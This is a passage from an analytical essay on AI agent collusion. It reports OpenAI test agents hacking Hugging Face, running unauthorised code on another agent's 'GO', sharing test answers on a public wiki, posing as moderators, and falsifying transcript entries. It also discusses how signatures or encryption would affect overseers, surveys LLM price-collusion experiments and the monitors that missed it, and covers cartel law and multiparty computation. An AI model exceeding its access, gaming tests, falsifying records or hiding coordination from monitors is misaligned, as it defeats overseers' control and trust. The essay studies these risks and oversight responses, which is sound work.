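Other agents accepted such risks. Some volunteered for experiments that were almost certain to ruin their own chance of a score, so that the rest could learn from the results. Recruiters looked for agents that were near the end of their computing budgets or believed the grader would disqualify them anyway, so many volunteers had little to lose. But one agent with a very large budget left also agreed, after others urged it to sacrifice itself.

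The model can account for this only if an agent's goal includes the success of others. An agent that values others' gains more than a tenth as much as its own would give up a score worth 1 so that 100 others gain 0.1 each. A penalty that falls on a single agent, such as a failed test, would then deter it less than the simple version of the model implies.

Why the agents cared about one another's success is less clear. About 95% of them ran on the same internal research model. OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate work to other agents, and believes that the habit of communicating spread from that training to tasks that were not set up for communication. Unlike the agents on Moltbook, these models had been able to learn from practice. According to OpenAI, the first message between agents that were supposed to be isolated was sent on 12 May, during a training run. OpenAI also found that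 the more severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during a run that contributed to the research model.

The agents also treated the board as a source of authority. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A different agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email because it would have meant manipulating a person, and the agent that had asked complied, although both were using a computer that agents had hacked.

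It is hard to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off several safeguards for the test and the research model was never meant for release. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The problem also extends beyond OpenAI. The law firm Steptoe cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which separate agents, most of them running Anthropic's Mythos 5, used a public code repository as a shared message board during security tests.

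All these agents worked for, or were being tested by, a single organisation, so they are poor evidence about a marketplace, where a purchasing agent and a sales agent run on different models and have different principals. They do establish a modest version of the premise, which is that some agents will coordinate against the people in charge of them, in large numbers and without any human encouragement.

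OpenAI's response includes training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task turns out to be impossible. In the incentive model, this reduces the gain from cheating. If developers instead relied on punishing the messages they caught, agents that could hide their messages would have a stronger reason to do so.

### Signed messages

The agents on the board did use cryptography. Early on 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Any agent could post under any name, and a second agent raised the concern in its reasoning that someone might do this maliciously. Soon after, an agent that coordinated many others began signing its messages.

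A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from the message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if someone has changed the message or signed with a different key. The coordinating agent posted its public key to the board so that others could verify its later orders.

Message signing spread quickly. The first public key appeared at 07:33 and the nineteenth at 09:50. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had posted keys and signed 429 messages. These were a tiny share of all messages, but signing began only on the last day the investigators studied. One agent created a key solely for high-stakes messages, such as orders to go ahead. Several agents verified the signatures they received, but at least one acted on a signed order without checking the signature. Agents that came to the board later also adopted the method.

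Under the scheme, the other agents could not have detected an impostor who was the first to post a key under somebody's name, because a key proves only that a series of messages came from the same agent.

Signing messages does not hide their contents, and it could have helped the investigators. Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether each name on the board belonged to one consistent agent, and they needed a nearly complete set of transcripts to become confident that it usually did. Valid signatures would have resolved much of that uncertainty directly.

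The agents seem to have been much less interested in secrecy than in proof of identity. Of the 4,489 files the investigators decoded, 28 were in a standard format for encrypted data. Wijk and colleagues do not discuss who encrypted them or why. The agents set up signatures within an hour, so they could presumably have encrypted the board too, but that would have defeated much of its purpose. The board grew because any agent that found it could read it and join in. Encryption would have made more sense for a smaller group that had finished recruiting.

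### Posts on a public wiki

The second incident involves about 18,000 posts by agents on a German wiki. The site collusion.wiki made the posts public on 4 September. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents gave themselves 3,700 different names over six weeks. The number of agents may well be different, since an agent could use several names and several agents could use the same one.

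The agents appear to have been working on a test that required them to look up a series of answers online. The researchers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), explained that the agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. Besides sharing answers, agents posed as the wiki's moderators and tried to predict which questions they would get next. They also noticed that the site's owner was deleting their messages.

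The four researchers use "collude" to mean working together to gain an advantage on the task in ways the developers had not intended. Like Motwani and colleagues, they do not require secrecy. They believe these agents were a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face. Their evidence is weaker than that of Wijk and colleagues because they had only the posts and could not examine the agents' reasoning or instructions. The link to OpenAI rested at first on what the agents wrote about themselves.

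OpenAI has since confirmed the link to the German wiki, though not to any other site, and promised a framework for disclosing similar events, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The researchers believe that OpenAI had already discovered the posts, and *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stayed quiet about them for weeks.

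Claims about further sites deserve more caution. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agents as "seemingly" built by OpenAI. By 10 September, a group of volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Axios reports that most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, much of the material lacks independent confirmation, and the volunteers usually cannot tell which company ran the agents.

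### What encryption would have changed

If the agents in July had encrypted everything on their board with keys that only they held, OpenAI could not have read the 63,000 messages and about 6,000 files in its copy. The number, size and timing of the entries would still have been visible, as would the damage at Hugging Face.

If the agents had encrypted their messages, OpenAI would also still have had the transcripts. These should include the plain text, since agents work with it directly, unless a program outside the logged steps handles it. OpenAI found most of the relevant transcripts by searching for the board's location and the two-letter marker, which agents could have left readable while encrypting the rest.

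The test with 100 random messages gives a rough idea of how much would have survived. The investigators found the action that posted the message in 93 cases, so the author's own record would probably have revealed the content in those cases. The share could have been lower in practice, because the investigators used each message's readable text to search for its author.

They would also have lost a valuable way to check whether their transcripts were complete. They learned that their early transcripts covered only a minority of the attack by finding messages about it on the board from authors missing from those transcripts. If the board had been encrypted, they could still have seen that authors were missing, but they would have struggled to tell whether those authors were involved in the attack.

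Some transcripts had gaps, some contained falsified entries, and models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. An overseer that can no longer read agents' messages depends more on records that the agents in July were already trying to alter.

Outsiders would have lost far more if the posts on the German wiki had been encrypted. The researchers would have found thousands of strange edits and perhaps suspected spam, but they could not have learned that the writers called themselves OpenAI agents or were sharing answers. The site's owner could have deleted the posts just as easily, but the public would probably not have found out whose agents had written them.

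Yet readable messages did not lead to timely detection in either case. The wiki was open to everyone for the whole six weeks, but outside researchers came across the posts only in late August, according to TechSpot. At OpenAI, a team noticed activity on an earlier message board in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know what that activity meant. They rebuilt the affected service, which incidentally erased the old board, and agents had started a new one by 8 July. The new board operated for 11 days before an alert about unusual credential use led OpenAI to investigate. By then, Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion itself and made it public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or did not act on several other signs.

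No one was reading the agents' reasoning during the test either. OpenAI used automated monitors to do this on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but had not switched them on for these evaluations. It calculates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans so openly, though OpenAI was assessing its own product and already knew what to look for. It now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

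## Algorithmic price collusion: coordination with no messages at all

Investigators used messages the agents left behind to work out what had happened in both 2026 incidents. Sellers can keep prices high without leaving such a record. Human sellers sometimes do this, and economists had a theory of how they do it long before software set prices.

### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose two suppliers sell similar servers, and each lets a sales agent set its price once per period. If both agents keep prices high, each supplier earns 10 per period. If one agent undercuts the other, its supplier takes most of the customers and earns 18 for one period. The other agent then cuts its price, and from then on both charge the competitive price and their suppliers earn 4 each per period. This retaliation is credible because an agent that expects its rival to charge the competitive price can do no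 better than charge it too.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much an agent values later profits. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what a profit of 1 in the next period is worth today. It is low for impatient sellers and for markets that may soon disappear. An agent that always keeps its price high earns

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

and an agent that undercuts earns

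18 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the high price is at least as profitable as undercutting if 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 18 − 14δ, so the discount factor δ must be at least 8/14, or about 0.57. At δ = 0.5, undercutting is worth 22 and keeping the high price is worth 20, while at δ = 0.6 the values are 24 and 25.

The agents need no promise or message for this; each only has to see the other's prices and expect retaliation. If the victim takes two periods to notice the cut, though, the cheater earns 18 twice, and the required discount factor rises to the square root of 8/14, about 0.76. Software that checks rivals' prices every hour makes high prices easier to sustain because it shortens this delay. It also shortens each period, which has the same effect because the next period's profit is then worth almost as much as the current one's.

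The calculation does not explain how two sellers would come to charge high prices. They could just as well charge the competitive price from the start, and neither would then have a reason to change.

### Programs that learned to retaliate

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each one kept a table with an entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every situation *s*, meaning the prices both sellers had just charged, and every price *a* it could charge next. The entry was an estimate of the total discounted profit that would follow. After each period, the program revised the entry it had just used:

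new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [profit + δ × best *Q* in the new situation]

The number α determines how quickly new experience replaces old. At first the programs chose prices at random, but over time they increasingly chose the price with the highest entry. They started with no knowledge of the market, could not send messages, and were not told to collude.

To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues compared the sellers' average profit π with the competitive profit π_N and with the profit π_M that each would make if a single monopolist set both prices:

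Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)

A Δ of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. The pairs reached between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. In a representative setting, Δ fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price too, as the theory predicts, and both prices then climbed back gradually, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the first program ended up worse off. Also as predicted, programs with a discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95 reached a Δ of only 16%, and programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not retaliate, did little better than competitive sellers.

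The most common objection is that the programs take too long to learn. In a typical setting, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down. A seller that changed its price every minute would need about 19 months, in a market where nothing else changed. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that prices began to rise much earlier.

Other critics doubt that the programs collude at all. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues in which similar prices arose because programs explored too little. Q-learning may also be unusual. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) matched seven other standard learning algorithms against one another in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings were near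 the competitive price.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software from about 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) compared stations' margins before and after adoption. According to Lee's summary, margins in places with two competing stations rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. An earlier version, from 2020, put the rise at 28%. If the software merely helped stations forecast demand, a station should have gained by adopting it alone, so the pattern suggests weaker competition. The main weakness is that the researchers could not observe which stations used the software and had to infer it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. They also could not inspect the software, so they could not tell whether it retaliated against price cuts.

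### Language models as price-setters

A language model can start setting prices without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each run lasted 300 periods. An agent saw both firms' prices over the previous 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

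Over 42 runs with two versions of the instructions, prices settled above the competitive level. Under the version that simply repeated the importance of profit, the firms earned close to monopoly profits. Prices were markedly lower under the other version, which pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. A shopkeeper choosing between these wordings would have had little reason to expect such a difference.

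Fish and colleagues then tested whether the agents kept prices high to avoid a price war. When they rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. This is good evidence that the agents acted on their notes, although the test also deleted other notes. It is weaker evidence that the agents originally set high prices to avoid price wars, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned one.

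The evidence is mixed on whether less patient agents charge lower prices, as the theory predicts. When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price hardly moved. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the time horizon in the instructions of agents built on DeepSeek-R1 and found the predicted effect. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price, a patient and an impatient one charged 10% more, and two impatient ones charged roughly the competitive price. Fish and colleagues did not specify how strongly agents should prefer earlier profits, which may be why their instruction had so little effect.

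The behaviour persists in models several generations newer than GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Profits corresponded to a Δ of about 43%.

Most of these experiments pair identical agents, whereas real competitors may buy different software. Lee set up markets with four sellers, using the cheapest current model from each of four companies. A seller earns 0.20 when all charge the monopoly price, 0.34 if it alone undercuts sharply, and 0.08 under competition. These profits are in nearly the same proportions as in the worked example. Markets with four Claude agents reached a Δ of 79%, those with four Gemini agents 72%, and those with four DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents gained nothing because they raised prices above even the monopoly level and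 drove customers away.

Mixing the models did not reliably restore competition. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the results for each model alone would suggest. Gemini charged the highest prices, its rivals priced a few cents below it, and it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. Retaliation that rare seems a weak deterrent, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the threat of retaliation keeps prices high. Some of these high prices may last because one seller tolerates being undercut slightly.

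Keppo and colleagues found collusion more fragile. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program also brought prices close to the competitive level, but pairing a large model with a smaller one did not. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Keppo and colleagues ran most of their experiments with a DeepSeek model, and Lee's DeepSeek agents were also poor at keeping prices up.

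The same model can behave differently depending on how a company connects it to the market. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents that saw a full list of rivals' prices and chose one price each period could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries and updated a range of prices only every 25 periods moved towards competition when they faced each other. An inspector who examined only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

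These results come from simulations. Companies such as Delta Air Lines have started to use generative AI in pricing, but Keppo and colleagues note that such systems are too new to have produced much public data. Still, the experiments show that agents do not need a hidden channel to keep prices high. The agents sent no messages, so an overseer could not have detected the coordination by reading transcripts.

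### How much a channel adds

In most of these experiments, every seller can see every price, but suppliers of servers may quote privately to each buyer. Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, analyse a market of this kind, in which each firm sees only its own sales. A firm that loses sales cannot tell whether a rival has secretly cut its price or customers are buying less. For a given discount factor, Awaya and Krishna identify conditions under which firms that communicate can earn almost as much as a monopolist, while firms that do not communicate always earn clearly less.

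Communication can help firms catch cheats even when the messages are cheap talk, meaning that they cost nothing to send and nobody can verify them. The firms report their sales to each other. While both charge the agreed price, their sales tend to rise and fall together, so honest reports roughly match. A firm that has secretly undercut the agreed price can lie about its sales, but its own sales are now a poor guide to what its rival will report, so the two reports will often fail to match. A mismatch can trigger a price war.

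Poor information can hurt colluders considerably. In an experiment where agents exchanged no messages, Keppo and colleagues gave one of two agents less access to market data, and the price increase fell from 22% to 7%. A channel should therefore help colluders most in markets where some agents have limited data, and less where prices are public.

Experiments with people suggest other circumstances in which talking helps collusion. Harrington, Hernan-Gonzalez and Kujal (2016), in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, found that people who could write to each other freely coordinated on high prices in every market structure tested. The advantage of free communication over price announcements alone was larger when there were more firms and when the firms were unequal. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for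 Collusion*, found that credible threats to punish cheating were the most effective messages.

Early experiments with language models found that communication moderately helped agents collude. In *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT* (2023), two GPT-4 agents that could not communicate settled on a price of about 7, between a competitive price of 6 and a cartel price of 8. When they could talk, they discussed price changes in advance, and their prices gradually went higher. Agents in *Shall We Team Up* (2024) colluded with or without communication but needed to communicate to reach the maximum profit.

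*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metals market with five sellers and five buyers, all language models. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices for 30 rounds. In ten sessions, each seller could send the other sellers one message per round. In another ten, sellers could not message each other.

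| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) |
| Sellers' total profit | $451 (381 to 521) | $613 (385 to 919) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Sellers with a channel showed more intention to coordinate in their private reasoning and asked for higher prices. But they earned less in total, so they must have sold fewer lots. The intervals overlap for both measures, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that a channel encourages attempts to collude than that it makes them profitable. The sellers could also see the market's bids and asking prices, so this was not the kind of market where Awaya and Krishna expect messages to help most.

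Agents may also use a channel less skilfully than people do. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), pairs of small language models traded in a simulated market and could send each other short messages. The models proposed acting together in many messages, but never used words such as "punish", "retaliate" or "cheat". More capable agents may do better. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents that had other ways to communicate used them to collude.

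### Why cartel cases depend on an agreement

Messages can matter much more in court than in the market. The main US competition statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits a "contract, combination or conspiracy" that restrains trade. European Union law similarly covers agreements and concerted practices. Neither charging a high price nor matching a competitor's price is in itself a cartel offence.

Tacit collusion is hard to prohibit in practice. A petrol station that follows its neighbour's price rise has done what many sensible sellers would do independently. A court could hardly order it to ignore its neighbour's prices, and a vaguer order might also discourage price cuts. Economic theory offers little help in drawing the line. Awaya and Krishna (2014) observed in an earlier version of their paper that the sharp legal distinction between tacit and explicit collusion is absent from the theory of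 repeated games. In that theory, retaliation sustains both. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, tried to connect the legal and economic approaches by asking when firms can reach collusive profits without communicating and when they would have to talk.

If two suppliers raise their prices on the same day, they may have agreed to do so or reacted to the same rise in costs. A message in which one proposes the increase and the other accepts can show that they agreed. Without such a message, plaintiffs need circumstantial evidence, such as a price rise that would have made sense only if the firm knew its rivals would follow. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled that a lawsuit cannot proceed on just parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy. Encrypting the agents' messages could therefore deprive prosecutors of their best evidence,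 even if the channel had barely raised the colluders' profits. Metadata would still show that the suppliers' agents had been in contact just before the increase, but contact alone seldom proves an agreement.

Agents that raise prices without communicating leave a larger gap, since there may be no agreement to find. Calvano and colleagues wrote that such behaviour would defy current policy. Officials have started to pressure the companies that use the software. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned in 2026, in remarks quoted by Fish and colleagues, that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a company acting in good faith can still have this problem. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it said no.

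Companies could instruct their agents not to collude, but it is unclear how well this works. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. Lee describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors in which telling agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

In the most prominent US case on pricing software, the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, a company that recommends rents to landlords, in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases and that its software used the data to recommend rents to all of them. On this theory, the plaintiffs did not need messages between landlords fixing rents, because the landlords' arrangements with RealPage connected them. RealPage's alleged role resembles that of facilitators in human cartels.

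In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. RealPage's software would have to stop using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and any private data used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance. In an experiment by Keppo and colleagues, restricting one agent's data weakened collusion, which they see as support for the government's case.

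Some states have gone further. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 restricts landlords' use of software that coordinates rents. A California law in force since January 2026 applies to all industries. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. But the law still requires a conspiracy or coercion, so it would probably not cover two suppliers whose separate agents watched public prices and learned not to undercut each other.

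### What readers of messages can miss

Agrawal and colleagues also added an overseer, itself a language model, that rated each round of the sellers' messages for signs of collusion, and they warned the sellers that they could lose their licences. The average trade price fell from $90.52 to $86.24. In another version, the chief executive sent a message threatening to shut down sellers with low profit margins. Under that pressure, the overseer made almost no difference to the average price, which was $96.26 without it and $96.16 with it.

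Monitors can also be wrong. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026), a monitor read one seller's messages in 50 simulated markets and found no collusion in any of them, though 40 involved collusion of some kind.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared what nine models wrote about their pricing decisions with the patterns in their actual prices. In markets with three sellers, GPT-5's reasoning most accurately described which firms influenced which, yet its prices stayed above the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that overseers cannot rely on monitoring the reasoning alone. However, the most collusive model in the study accurately reported that it meant to cooperate, which a reader could have noticed, so the subtitle's claim that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion is too strong.

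Deciding what to do with an honest explanation is harder. An agent that writes "I will match my rival to avoid a price war" has told its overseer exactly what it is doing, but this doesn't show that anyone made an agreement, and a competitive seller might write much the same. An overseer with full access to messages and reasoning can therefore still be unable to tell whether anything improper has happened.

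### Auditing prices and algorithms

An authority can instead examine what sellers do and look for prices above the competitive level, but it then has to estimate that level, which depends on costs and demand. A shortage of memory chips, for example, would raise every supplier's price at about the same time, which could easily look like collusion.

An auditor with a copy of the pricing software can repeat the experiment of Calvano and colleagues by forcing a price cut and watching for retaliation. This test can also produce false alarms, since competing sellers respond to each other's cuts. Fish and colleagues found that their agents tended to follow a rival's last price up or down, which fits both a scheme of rewards and punishments and ordinary competition. In the experiment of Calvano and colleagues, both programs lowered their prices still further after a small forced cut, then returned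 to the old level. This is stronger evidence of collusion because it is hard to explain except as punishment.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), by Hartline and co-authors, proposes a test that uses a seller's own records. The auditor takes each price the seller charged and asks whether the seller would have earned more by charging some other price on all those occasions, given what its rivals were charging at the time. The average missed profit is the seller's calibrated regret:

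*R* = (1/*T*) × Σ_p max_p′ Σ_{t: p_t = p} [*u*_t(*p*′) − *u*_t(*p*)]

Here *T* is the number of periods, *p*_t is the price the seller charged in period *t*, and *u*_t(*p*) is the profit it would have made in that period at price *p*. In the worked example, a seller that keeps its price high earns 10 when it could have earned 18, so its regret is 8. A seller charging the competitive price could not have earned more, so its regret is 0. A seller that gives up 8 in every period either prices badly or expects something in return.

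The auditor sets a threshold, and the test must fail, with high probability, any seller whose plausible regret is at least twice that threshold. It should also pass good algorithms that have collected enough data. Sellers need this data because working out what a different price would have earned takes some evidence about demand at that price. Hartline and co-authors therefore look for tests that let sellers adapt any good algorithm to gather the data at a small cost.

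A more lenient test would check only whether charging a single price throughout would have earned more. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that this test is too weak, because a rival can manipulate an algorithm that meets only the lenient standard into charging high prices. The paper also introduces a refined audit, which assumes the highest calibrated regret compatible with the data. This audit is as permissive as possible while still reliably failing sellers with lasting calibrated regret. An honest seller with poor records could still fail because it cannot show that its prices were sensible.

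Incompetent pricing could also set off false alarms. The GPT agents in Lee's markets charged more than a monopolist would and gained nothing from it. They would probably have failed the audit, because each could have earned more by cutting its price. A regulator might want to know about such prices but would be wrong to treat them as evidence of successful collusion.

The test can also miss real collusion. Hartline and colleagues show that an algorithm can pass by pretending to have higher costs than it does. If each server seems to cost more to supply, selling more servers at a lower price seems less profitable, and a collusive price can look like the best choice. Encrypting the agents' messages would not interfere with this kind of audit, but the auditor would need reliable information about the supplier's costs.

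## Secure multiparty computation: doing without a trusted go-between

Companies that divide a market among themselves need to know how much the others sell, but they are still rivals and would rather not show one another their books. Human cartels have often given their figures to an outsider who does the calculations. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its input secret, so a cartel no longer needs the outsider. It is therefore a good test of the premise that cryptographic tools remove obstacles that have limited human conspiracies.

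### Three hospitals and an average

Suppose three hospitals want to know the average recovery time after an operation, but none wants to disclose its own figure. The figures are 10, 14 and 12 days. If the hospitals all trusted the same clerk, each could tell the clerk its figure, and the clerk would announce the average and forget the rest. In *Cryptography and Game Theory*, Dodis and Rabin describe the general problem, in which parties that distrust one another communicate to evaluate a function on their inputs.

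The hospitals can do without the clerk by splitting each figure into random shares. They calculate modulo 100, so only the last two digits of any sum count. Hospital A, whose figure is 10, picks two random numbers, say 37 and 58. It then chooses 15 as the third share because the three add up to 110, which counts as 10. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other hospitals over a private line. The others do the same with their figures.

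| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure (10) | 37 | 58 | 15 | 110, counts as 10 |
| B's figure (14) | 62 | 81 | 71 | 214, counts as 14 |
| C's figure (12) | 5 | 44 | 63 | 112, counts as 12 |
| Announced sum | 104, counts as 4 | 183, counts as 83 | 149, counts as 49 | 136, counts as 36 |

Each hospital adds up the three shares it holds and announces the result. These sums add up to 36, so the average is 12 days. This works because the hospitals added the same nine numbers that make up their figures, only in a different order.

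Hospital A has seen one of B's shares, 62, which could be a share of any figure. It can subtract its own 10 from the total and infer that the other two figures add up to 26, but it cannot tell whether they are 14 and 12 or 13 and 13. It would have learned just as much from the clerk. Cryptographers define security by this comparison, calling a protocol secure if dishonest participants can learn or achieve no more than they could if an ideal trusted party did the calculation. Karthikeyan and colleagues define privacy for AI agents similarly. They assume the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the language models write, and require that the attacker still cannot distinguish the real system from an ideal one that gives access only to authorised data.

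Even with an ideal clerk, the answer itself can reveal something about the inputs. If there were only two hospitals, each could work out the other's figure from the average. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, note that Japan's competition authority did not allow producers of titanium sponge to exchange even industry totals, because the industry had only two firms.

### What AC-Treuhand did for its clients

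A facilitator is an outside party that collects information for a cartel and helps police its agreement. The Zurich consultancy AC-Treuhand worked for several cartels, and two long legal disputes produced a detailed record of what it did.

Between 1971 and 1999, the main European producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics and rubber, fixed prices and divided the market among themselves. AC-Treuhand took over as their go-between at the end of 1993. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel* (2003), it organised meetings and produced "pink" and "red" papers listing the agreed market shares, which nobody could take off its premises. It also reimbursed participants' travel expenses so that their trips left no trace.

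The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10 December 2003* (2003) describes how the producers enforced their agreement. An independent body, from 1993 AC-Treuhand, closely monitored their detailed sales data. If a company's sales departed from its intended share, the cartel arranged compensation or moved customers between members. The Commission also found that AC-Treuhand proposed market shares and mediated conflicts.

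AC-Treuhand disputed much of this. In *AC-Treuhand AG v Commission of the European Communities* (Court of First Instance, 2008), it admitted that it had kept copies of the cartel's founding agreements in its safe and had calculated deviations from the quotas until 1995 or 1996. But it argued that its market statistics were lawful and gave each producer only the total market volume and that producer's own share, with no information about competitors. It said the producers exchanged their detailed figures by fax and at separate meetings, under a system that Akzo, the largest producer, ran without AC-Treuhand.

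One of the members could have done the supervising, but the European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015) explains that a competition authority may treat a supervising member as the cartel's ringleader, which would rule out immunity for confessing. Akzo confessed first and paid no fine. AC-Treuhand accused it of exploiting the ringleader rule by exaggerating the consultancy's role to draw attention away from Akzo's own.

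The Commission fined AC-Treuhand only €1,000, because pursuing a facilitator was new, while the fines for the whole cartel came to nearly €70 million. In 2009, it fined AC-Treuhand €174,000 twice, for similar work in two cartels in heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. AC-Treuhand appealed, and the Advocate General, who advises the EU's highest court, took its side. Mondaq's *Advocate General Wahl issues opinion on liability of cartel facilitators* reports his view that a consultancy cannot be liable for facilitating a cartel unless it operates on the affected market or a neighbouring one. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that view in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015). It found that nothing in the wording of the prohibition restricts it to firms active on the affected market, and it held AC-Treuhand liable because the firm had contributed actively and in full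 knowledge of the facts.

A facilitator is useful to a cartel but also dangerous, since it stores incriminating papers and knows everyone involved. A cartel that could do the facilitator's calculations cryptographically would avoid that danger. But this may not have helped AC-Treuhand's clients much. Akzo, a member of the peroxides cartel, exposed it, and according to the European Law Blog, one of the producers in the heat stabilisers cartel blew the whistle on that one. Both companies could have done so even if there had been no facilitator.

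Many cartels also operate without a trusted go-between. Marshall and Marx classified 22 major cartel decisions that the Commission took between 2000 and 2005, and found third-party facilitators in 11 of them. The sample includes only cartels that the Commission caught, so if facilitators help cartels stay hidden, they may be more common among those that escaped.

### Why members may prefer to know less

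Some cartels have deliberately limited what their members can see of one another's sales, although economists usually hold that colluding firms benefit from seeing as much as possible of one another's prices and sales, because they can then detect cheating. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes how Italian sellers of isostatic graphite, a material used in electrodes and semiconductors, passed a calculator around the table at their meetings. Each secretly entered its own sales, so that everyone saw only the total. Plasterboard producers gave their figures in confidence to a consultant, who returned the sum. A cartel in copper plumbing tubes at first circulated a spreadsheet of each producer's deliveries but later had a statistical bureau send out only aggregates. All these firms were already breaking the law, so they are unlikely to have limited the exchange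 in order to comply with it.

Sugaya and Wolitzky distinguish three effects of giving cartel members more information. More information strengthens the cartel by helping members notice cheating and adjust their prices to market conditions. But it also weakens the cartel by helping a member choose the best time and price for cheating.

An example shows how this third effect works. Suppose two suppliers of servers have agreed to stay out of each other's home regions. In each season, demand in a region is weak or strong with equal probability, and the home supplier charges 8 or 10 accordingly. An intruder can supply one server there at a cost of 6. If it doesn't know whether demand is weak or strong, it can charge just under 8 and earn almost 2 for certain, or charge just under 10 and earn almost 4 half the time. Either way it expects about 2. If it knows that demand is strong, it can earn almost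 4. The home supplier always notices an intrusion and retaliates, which costs the intruder 2.5 in later profits. This deters a supplier that doesn't know the level of demand, but one that does will invade in every strong season.

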